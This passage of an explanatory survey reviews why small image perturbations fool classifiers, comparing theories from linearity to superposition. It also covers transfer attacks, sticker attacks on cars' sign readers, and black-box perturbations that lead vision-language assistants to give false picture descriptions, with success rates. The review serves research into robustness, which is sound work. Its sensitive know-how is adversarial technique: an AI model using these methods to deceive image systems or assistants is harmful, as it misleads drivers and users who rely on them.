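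The problem remains with robust models. The pictures that Reznik and colleagues used to make two robust classifiers give different answers are a kind of class visualisation. Even on pictures that all ten viewers put in the same class, each classifier matched the viewers' choice only about half the time. So a picture can score highly for one class on a robust model yet look to every viewer like an object from another class.

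### Visualisation in vision-language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to models that process text as well as images. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) used Direct Ascent Synthesis to study at which layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open vision-language model, a word and a picture of the same thing begin to have similar representations. They took the model's activations for a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer and subtracted the average over 100 other words. They then adjusted a grey image over 600 steps to make its activations at that layer point in the same direction as this difference. Finally, they asked GPT-5 what the image showed.

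They tried over 100 words. At the first of the model's 34 layers, and with a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only the animals. Success at the first layer is notable because earlier studies had found that text and images align in the middle or late layers. Failure proves little, as Wybitul and colleagues point out, because the search may have missed a suitable image.

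At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell sharply in nearly every category that had done well at earlier layers. The group found no such drop for animals in another model, InternVL 3 8B, so the drop may be specific to Gemma or to how they measured similarity there. Many of the pictures contained words describing the concept, even at the first layer, much as CLIP's had.

GPT-5 recognised many pictures that people would not easily recognise. Wybitul and colleagues argue that GPT-5's recognition is good enough for their purpose, because a pattern that exploits the quirks of one model shouldn't work on another. But adversarial examples and fooling images often transfer between networks. Pictures that people can also recognise are therefore better evidence that the model links the word to the thing's appearance.

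## Why such small perturbations are enough

Researchers still disagree about why a few grey levels are enough to change a network's label. Any explanation has to fit at least five observations:

- Nearly every image has an adversarial example close to it, not just the unusual ones.
- Random noise of the same length rarely changes the label.
- The perturbations that fool ordinary networks look like noise to people.
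- Perturbations made for one network often fool another.
- Training a network to be robust usually costs it some accuracy on clean images.

Random noise is the easiest of these observations to explain, because its effects on the score nearly cancel, as the linear example showed. The other observations are more useful for distinguishing between the explanations.

### Rare pockets in image space

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of image space. These pockets would be so improbable that a test set never contains an image from one, but so densely scattered that nearly every image has one nearby. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a number picked at random is almost never rational.

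This explanation fits the fact that random noise is harmless, but it doesn't explain why some of the group's adversarial examples also fooled networks trained on the other half of the data. If the pockets were accidents of training, two separately trained networks should have them in different places.

Goodfellow and colleagues then moved away from an image in the direction of the gradient's sign and recorded the classifier's label at each distance. The wrong label persisted over a long continuous stretch. This suggests that adversarial examples, at least those found by gradient searches, lie in large regions just across a decision boundary rather than in tiny holes.

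### Near-linearity and tilted boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite explanation in 2014, that networks are too linear. In a linear classifier, tiny changes to every pixel value add up, and the more values there are, the larger the total. Networks built from ReLU or maxout units, which are used partly because they are easy to train, are piecewise linear, so they should have the same weakness. The fast gradient sign method supports this explanation because it succeeds using only one gradient.

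Linearity may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that behave like linear classifiers and learn the same task should end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial examples for a maxout network and giving them to two simpler classifiers. A linear softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong label for 84.6% of the examples that both got wrong. For a radial-basis-function network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%.

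Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected in 2016 that a larger number of pixels can't be the reason, because the score of the original image grows too. Replacing each input pixel of a two-class linear classifier with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, each with the old weight, lets the perturbation shift the score four times as far. But it also makes the image's weighted sum four times as large, and the margin grows by the same factor if the constant b is scaled to match. The L-infinity distance, which is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁, therefore stays the same.

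What matters, on their account, is the angle of the decision boundary. Suppose that images differ in two measurements. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second has nothing to do with the class and varies very little, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses only the first measurement has its boundary at a distance of 1 from every image. If it instead computes

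s = x₁ + 10x₂,

the second term typically adds or subtracts about 0.1, so the classifier still makes practically no errors. But the distance to the boundary is now only about 1/√101, or 0.1. The boundary has tilted until it runs close to the data, in a direction in which the data hardly vary. Ordinary test images can't reveal the tilt, because they don't extend far enough in that direction.

Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt to overfitting, so better regularisation should reduce it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built an example in which overfitting is the cause. His images are either all black or all white, with values near −1 or +1 and slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can solve the task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of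 the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each value by 0.01 was then enough to flip the label of almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

Both kinds of noise are essential to this result, so it may not apply to photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it mostly doesn't, since the perturbations contain information that helps to label new photographs. They also object to near-linearity as a full explanation, because some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails, and less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

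### High-dimensional geometry

Other explanations require no fault in the network except a small error rate. Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied this in 2018 with a classifier that has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point is on.

In high dimensions, a classifier's errors can be rare and still lie close to almost every point. Take a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and suppose that a classifier mislabels one point in a thousand, all of them inside a single round cap. Each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045, so a cap of this size starts 3.09 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of 0.138. Half of all points lie on the cap's side of the equator and are therefore within about 0.14 of an error. About 99% are within 0.24. These distances are small compared with the distance between two random points on the sphere, which is typically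 1.41.

Moving the errors out of the cap would not leave fewer points near them, because a classical theorem about spheres shows that a cap has fewer points near it than any other region of the same area. The distances shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of dimensions n grows. In 150,528 dimensions, the cap would start at a height of just 0.008.

In 2018, Ali Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to other distributions, including images with pixel values between 0 and 1, provided that the probability isn't too concentrated in small regions. Photographs may not meet this condition, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and photographs therefore fill very little of the available space. Replacing each pixel with four copies quadruples the number of dimensions without adding any variation. Nobody can calculate how strong a limit the theorem sets for natural images, because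 nobody can write down their probability distribution.

Ilyas and colleagues reply that people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections, which the geometric argument can't explain. One CIFAR-10 network is provably robust to perturbations of up to 8/255 on 32% of test images, although it mislabels more than half of the unperturbed images. On a sphere, errors that common would be extremely close to nearly every point. The geometric argument also doesn't explain why perturbations transfer to other classifiers, or why adversarial training moves errors further from the images even though it often makes errors more frequent.

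Related work derives the distance to the nearest error from how often a network fails under random noise. Ilyas and colleagues accept this connection but point out that it does not explain why the network fails under noise.

### Features that predict labels but that people don't use

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the effect to the images themselves. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, and that training only for accuracy does nothing to discourage a network from using them. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes this as training being "too smart". In the sphere example, by contrast, training falls slightly short, and the geometry explains why small perturbations are enough.

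For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min over r of y · f(x + r)] > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

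A variation on the tilted boundary shows how such features lead to adversarial examples. In this version, the first measurement averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.032. The second is a much better guide to the class because its spread is so small relative to its average. The most accurate classifier gives the two measurements weights of 1 and 100 and is right 99.95% of the time, but a change of length 0.11 moves a typical image to its boundary. A classifier that uses only the first measurement has a boundary at a typical distance of 1, but it is right only 84% of the time.

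In Tanay and Griffin's version, the narrow direction is irrelevant to the class, so straightening the boundary does not reduce accuracy. Here the direction is informative, so robustness lowers accuracy by 16 points, and more training data will not change that. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian data of this kind, adversarial training makes the classifier act as though the data had extra spread in every direction, which reduces the weight on the second measurement.

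#### Training on images that look mislabelled

Their best-known experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain real information about the target class. It has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Use PGD to perturb every training image towards some target class, with an L2 length of at most 0.5.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class. A picture of a bird perturbed towards "cat" gets the label "cat", although it still looks like a bird.
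4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
5. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. The group chose target classes either at random for each image or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list. They repeated the experiment with a perturbation budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad animal classes.

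| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed targets are the harder test because every bird in the training set is labelled "cat". A bird's visible shape therefore predicts its training label perfectly, but a network that relied on visible shapes would call every test bird a cat and score close to zero. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learnt a good deal from the perturbations.

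A second experiment removed the fragile features instead. For each training image, the group started from a randomly chosen photograph and adjusted its pixels until a robust model's last hidden layer responded to both images in the same way. They gave the new image the training image's label, then trained a network on the new images without adversarial training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, L2 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, L2 0.5 |
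|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust model | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary model | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The last two rows used the same number of pixels and the same training method, so neither can be the whole explanation. The procedure uses an adversarially trained network to make the images, and it resembles distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. But the group got the same results with new networks of a different architecture, so the images don't just encode the old network's weights.

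The account also explains transfer, because networks that learn from the same kind of photographs should pick up many of the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learnt most from those images were also, when trained normally, the most easily fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

#### The published discussion

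Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. His comment appears with those of other researchers, and the replies, in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). With random targets, visible features start out unrelated to the new labels, so even a slight push towards the target class gives a network something to learn from. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust linear features alone and got 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test images right. He compares this with an accuracy of 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Leakage may therefore explain over a third of the CIFAR-10 accuracy, and more if non-linear robust features leak too.

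With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.81%, worse than guessing would. Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had designed the fixed-target version to rule out this kind of leakage. The 43.7% result, though lower, is therefore the better evidence for their claim.

Nakkiran's main objection was that adversarial examples without any useful features also exist. Each step of his attack raised the target class's probability in one ResNet18 and the correct class's probability in ten others. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, these examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained one predict the target class only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

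He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The "shifted" column gives the share of test images that received the next label in the list, which is the label one would expect from a network that had learnt the visible shapes.

| Perturbations | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
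| PGD, L2 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the correct labels from Nakkiran's perturbations, so something like Szegedy's accidental pockets does exist and is easy to find by looking for it. Under L-infinity, visible shapes had more influence than the perturbations even with ordinary PGD, which suggests that the balance between the two depends on the details of the experiment.

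Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other models, and that a model trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images, which strengthens the link between the two properties. Their reply seems right. Nakkiran's result limits how much the feature account explains, but it supports the account's explanation of transfer.

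Nakkiran also considers Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature empty, because every data set has features that meet it. For example, if a useless, fragile pattern is added to a robust feature, the sum still correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation. The sum therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although the fragile part carries no information. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such combinations but argue that a network trained on them would not have done well on clean images. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they also grant that not every architecture has to learn the useful non-robust features in a data set.

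### Interference between features that share dimensions

Unlike the feature account, a newer explanation describes what happens inside the network. It uses the idea of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied in small models in 2022. A layer with n units has only n directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most images, the network can represent many more than n features by letting their directions overlap slightly. Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

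Suppose a network's reading of "fur" overlaps with 50 other features, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1 times its strength. On a typical image, two of the 50 are present at a strength of 1, so they shift the reading by at most 0.2. A threshold that sets any reading below 0.25 to zero removes this interference. An attacker then changes every feature by at most 0.05, choosing each sign to raise the reading. The change to "fur" itself contributes 0.05, and the other 50 contribute 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25. The total of 0.30 is above the threshold, so the network detects fur where there is none. Without the overlaps, the same attack would produce a reading of only 0.05.

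Such a perturbation would look like noise because it makes tiny changes to 50 features unrelated to fur. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow's linear argument, but the terms in the sum are features whose representations overlap in the network.

#### Small models and a real network

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this first in small models that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data leads a model to store more of them, which increases superposition. They measured how much an attack increased the reconstruction error when it could change the input by up to a tenth of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, and the correlation was about 0.99 in a version of the experiment that used a different attack. The main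 exception was a dip in vulnerability when the models stored features in opposite pairs.

Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features per unit, and the average interference in an ordinary model was about twice that in a robust one. In these small models, then, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other.

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 models trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Since nobody knows these networks' true features, they trained sparse autoencoders on the layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few items in a large learnt dictionary. With the same number of items allowed, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more robust models more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more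 dictionary items than clean ones. In the network's last stage, the average rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but barely changed under the fast gradient sign method.

Lower reconstruction error is indirect evidence, since adversarial training might make a network's activity easier to rebuild for some other reason, though Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of one. They also acknowledge a more important gap, which is that they had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network. Their causal test in real networks can therefore show only whether robustness affects superposition, not whether superposition makes those networks vulnerable.

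#### The geometry of interference

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first posted October 2025) examines which features an attack uses. Its example has three classes in two dimensions, where class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). To move an input from class 1 to class 2, the best attack changes each class's evidence in proportion to the overlap of that class's direction with (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2, the overlap is 0 and the attack does not change its evidence. If class 3 has the direction (1, −1)/√2, the overlap is −√2 and the attack lowers its evidence sharply, although class 3 is neither the original class nor the target.

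They tested the formula on small networks that had to decide which of k classes had the most evidence after squeezing the input through m dimensions. The perturbations that PGD found were almost parallel to the predicted ones, with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97, where random directions gave 0. Robust accuracy fell as more classes shared the same space:

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
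|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Results from the same networks suggest that attacks transfer when training runs arrange the classes similarly. With uncorrelated inputs, each run arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between runs. The transfer rate rose to 33% at an intermediate level of correlation, and to 98% when the correlation was so strong that every run arrived at nearly the same arrangement.

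One experiment used vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. When this layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. For instance, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16.

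But widening the layer hardly made the networks more robust. Going from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the share of correctly labelled images that were still labelled correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability isn't due only to a lack of capacity. The figures are also evidence against interference at the last layer being the main cause, since removing most of it left the networks about as easy to fool.

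This is a partial test of the missing causal direction, and the result was negative for that one layer. Interference in earlier layers could still matter. Arora et al. (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that the deep-network analysis relies on the class directions and doesn't recover features from intermediate layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

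#### Replies since then

If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They used sparse autoencoders too, but computed each dictionary item's share pᵢ of the total activity and from that an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally active items give F = 4, and rarely used items add little. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the amount of superposition.

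In networks with only two classes to tell apart, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, F fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones, but the rise disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. The paper concludes that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while those without it have to drop some. It leaves open whether superposition causes vulnerability.

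These results may not conflict with those of Gorton and Lewis. Sorting images into 1,000 ImageNet classes is a hard task for a network the size of ResNet18, and Bereska and colleagues would expect a reduction in such cases. But if total superposition determined vulnerability, it would be hard to explain a robust network with up to four times as many effective features in its deep layers. How the features are arranged might matter more. Gorton and Lewis had already noticed that their small robust models were more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

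Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. He trained the same kind of small model on 100 features, 30 of them strong and 70 of them 30 times fainter, to represent non-robust features. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity he tried, while ordinary training dropped none at two of them. On this view, adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards fragile features, leaving fewer to store.

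The set-up makes this result likely. A faint feature never exceeds 0.2, while the attack could change the input by a length of roughly 1, so it could erase or create any faint feature. Elimadi also chose levels of sparsity at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. The models reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them, so "non-robust" here means that a feature is faint, not that it predicts a label.

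### Where the predictions differ

Most of these explanations are compatible. Near-linearity explains why a gradient is useful to an attacker, but not which directions the network is sensitive to. In the feature account, those directions come from the data, and superposition describes how the network might store them. Overfitting can add fragile directions that have no use, as in Nakkiran's black and white squares. The explanations differ on how much each factor contributes, and they imply different remedies.

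| Explanation | Why perturbations transfer | What should make networks more robust |
|---|---|---|
| Rare pockets | No reason given | Training images that reach the pockets |
| Near-linearity | Networks learn similar weights | Less linear networks |
| Tilted boundaries | Networks tilt in similar directions, if the data cause it | Regularisation |
| High-dimensional geometry | No reason given | An error rate very close to zero |
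| Non-robust features | Networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data | Removing those patterns or training against them |
| Superposition | Similar data lead to similar arrangements | More room for the same features |

Regularisation should make a network harder to fool by straightening a tilted boundary, but Stevinson and colleagues suspect that it can do the opposite. When they increased weight decay in a vision transformer from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between class overlaps and the attack's effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They didn't report the networks' robust accuracy, so it isn't clear that the extra interference made them easier to fool.

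More training data should also help if overfitting causes adversarial examples, but more data alone shouldn't stop a network from relying on fragile features that remain useful however many images it sees. Adding synthetic images has improved robustness, but those gains came with adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues expect this, because a network that has to discard fragile features has less information to use in each image and so needs more images.

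The accuracy that robust networks lose on clean images offers another test. If they lose it because they stop using predictive patterns, some loss should remain however large the network is. A wide enough network should avoid the loss, though, if it comes from having to store features further apart. The loss does seem smaller in the largest robust models, but those models were also trained on far more images, so the extra data could explain the difference. A better experiment would vary the width and keep the training data fixed.

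## What adversarial vulnerability says about the reliability of image classifiers

An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about three in four ImageNet test photographs correctly, but an attacker who can change each pixel value by four grey levels can make it mislabel practically all of them. Many researchers conclude that such networks are less reliable than their test scores suggest. Their argument has three premises:

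1. Test accuracy is an average over images drawn from the same source as the training images.
2. Close to almost every one of those images lies another that the network gets wrong.
3. Either somebody will give the network such images, or their existence shows that it relies on the wrong evidence.

If all three hold, test accuracy overstates reliability.

### What a test score covers

The first premise follows from how researchers build benchmarks, and one can fairly reply that nobody should read more into a test score than that. Goodfellow describes two ways for an attacker to escape the test conditions. The attacker can submit unusual images, or find one image that the classifier gets wrong and submit it repeatedly, which takes no optimisation. The ordinary ResNet-50 mislabels 23.5% of unaltered test photographs, so an attacker who tries them at random needs about four attempts on average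 (1/0.235) to find an error, and can then make the network fail every time by resubmitting that photograph.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this the test-set attack and point out that many defences against small perturbations make it easier by raising the error rate on ordinary images. The ResNet-50 with adversarial training mislabels 36% of unaltered photographs, so the same person needs fewer than three attempts on average.

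The second premise holds for ordinary networks but is too strong for image classifiers in general. For nearly three quarters of CIFAR-10 test images, no attack has yet made the most robust model misclassify the image by changing each pixel value by at most eight grey levels.

Random noise as small as an adversarial perturbation rarely changes a label, so a camera's sensor noise is unlikely to produce an adversarial example by chance. Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on Gilmer's paper about how much this rarity matters. He thinks it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between networks. For most undefended networks, the image that the fast gradient sign method produces from a photograph is very likely to be misclassified. Random sampling would never hit that exact image, because a single image takes up no volume, but an attacker can find it with one gradient.

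### Whether attackers need invisible changes

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that real attackers behave as the research assumes. They sort attackers by which inputs each is free to submit, and look for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given image with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped so that copyright software misses it |
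| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past both face recognition and a guard |
| Anything with the right content | An advertisement sent as image spam |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Most papers on defences study something close to the case in the first row. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that could be attacked only with an invisible change, and found no convincing case. An invisible change would often help an attacker, but an attacker who couldn't make one would make a larger change or start from another image.

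An attacker could make a self-driving car miss a stop sign by putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down, without the subtle perturbation used in the usual motivating example. Either method works on every car in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind knocks signs over too, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras would do better with a spray that overexposes photographs of the number plate than with a subtle perturbation, because people may review the pictures and could still read a perturbed plate.

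Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether robustness to small changes carries over to larger, harmless ones. They took the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence under L-infinity, and changed only the background pixels of its input images, so that the digits stayed readable. Accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line at a random angle across the digit, without using the network's weights or training data. It took a median of six attempts to make the network misclassify the digit.

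Gilmer and colleagues make a strong criticism of papers that justify small-perturbation defences by appealing to security. Goodfellow himself calls the norm-limited problem a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and difficult. But the criticism does less to weaken the argument about reliability. An attacker who can make any change can also make a tiny one, so a network that fails against the most restricted attacker also fails against the others. The criticism mainly undermines the inference that a network which withstands tiny changes is secure.

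### Fooling a network without access to it

Attackers seldom have the weights of the network they want to fool, so their success largely depends on transfer, which means that examples made on one network also fool another. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested over a hundred transfer methods under the same conditions. In their main tests, they used only a ResNet-50 to make untargeted adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 grey levels, and then tested the examples on other networks. The table shows the percentage of examples that each network mislabelled for three of the methods.

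| Network tested | Repeated sign steps | Sign steps with momentum | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (used to make the examples) | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| VGG-16 | 36.5 | 57.9 | 98.8 |
| Inception v3 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 7.5 | 14.5 | 90.6 |
| Vision transformer (Swin) | 15.7 | 28.1 | 96.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 39.7 | 40.6 | 60.9 |
| Network behind DiffPure | 8.7 | 13.3 | 88.9 |

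Repeated sign steps, which are nearly the same as PGD, fit the perturbation too closely to the ResNet-50. Momentum helps by averaging the gradient over past steps. OPS, the strongest method that uses a single network, computes gradients through many random transformations and disturbances of the image, so the perturbation depends less on that network's quirks. The DiffPure defence adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model before classification.

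The adversarially trained network looks oddly weak in the first column. The rates include photographs that the network would have mislabelled anyway, and these probably account for most of the 39.7%. If so, even OPS adds only about 20 points.

An attacker can also optimise adversarial examples against several networks at once. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment in which Liu and colleagues optimised images against four ImageNet networks and tested them on a fifth. The fifth network labelled at most 6% of the images correctly, whichever network they held out.

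These results show that an attacker doesn't need access to the network. They don't show that the attack can be invisible, because people looking for changes this large can often see them. A change of 16 levels is four times the usual ImageNet budget, and Liu's perturbations averaged about 17 levels root-mean-square.

### Printed pictures, objects and traffic signs

Adversarial perturbations can survive being printed and photographed, even though a camera changes an image's angle, lighting and sharpness. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed adversarial examples, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3. When the fast gradient sign method had changed each pixel value by up to 16 levels, the classifier got about two thirds of the photographs wrong. Examples made with many small steps survived photography less well, probably because it more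 easily disrupts their finely tuned patterns.

Anish Athalye and colleagues made perturbations survive by including the expected changes in the optimisation. Instead of raising the target's probability for one image, they solved

maximise the average over t of log p(target | t(x + r)),

where t is a random change of viewpoint, lighting or distance. In 2017 they 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised texture, and Inception v3 called it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, also in 2017, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their own sign classifier read it as a speed limit in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The stickers were plainly visible, though they could pass for graffiti.

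In these experiments the researchers had full access to the network. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader on the road, even when the researchers had no access to the reader's internal workings.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how typical that was in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, using four recent cars from leading brands in the US. They tried three published methods that use stickers to hide a sign from the car's detector, and made the stickers for each method with two networks. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and network. They ran each combination three times.

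Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%, although the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on unseen academic networks. The method with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, never worked. Both successful combinations targeted the same car's stop-sign reader, and each worked three times out of three. One used the method with the lowest published rate, 18.9%, so results on academic networks were a poor guide to which methods would work on the cars.

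Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory of signs is a major reason the attacks failed. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. To fool a car that remembers signs, a sticker must hide the sign at every moment when the car might detect it. If the sticker has a 90% chance of working at each of 20 independent moments, it has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of working at all of them. Memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because the car has to detect it only once. A fake sign with a 5% chance of fooling the car at each moment has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20. Real video frames aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

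However, the results for individual cars fit this explanation poorly. The one car without such a memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader, while the car that failed had one. At least some of the attacks must have failed simply because they didn't transfer. The tests also took place in sunshine at 5 miles an hour, and the group had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had released the original code.

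An attack that works on one commercial product may fail on another, and an attacker can't tell from tests on academic networks which products it will work on. But an attack that makes one model of car misread every altered stop sign is serious for the people who drive that model, whatever the average failure rate across products.

### Assistants that describe pictures

Today's widely used image-reading systems are general assistants that answer in words, so attackers try to get a false description instead of a wrong class. Outsiders can't compute gradients for the commercial models, so they usually perturb a photograph until several open image networks represent it much like a chosen target picture, and hope that the assistant's vision component will do the same.

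*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% for this approach on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used a single CLIP network at a budget of 16 levels and succeeded 80% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4o. The two GPT models detected 10% and 24% of the attacks.

Newer models are still vulnerable. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* improved the first of these methods by using four CLIP networks and averaging gradients over ten crops of the photograph at each step. The table gives the improved method's success rates on current models at three budgets.

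| Model | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested only at 16 levels, gave the false description 97% of the time. With 1,000 picture pairs instead of 100, the rates at 16 levels were somewhat lower, between 52% and 61% for the GPT-6 models. The figures are also rather noisy, since GPT-6 Luna's rate was 76% instead of 58% in another run at the same budget.

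Success here means that a language model judged the description to match the target picture. On a stricter test, which required the description to contain every keyword people had chosen for the target, the success rate was 20% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Many of the false descriptions therefore captured the gist of the target but not all of it.

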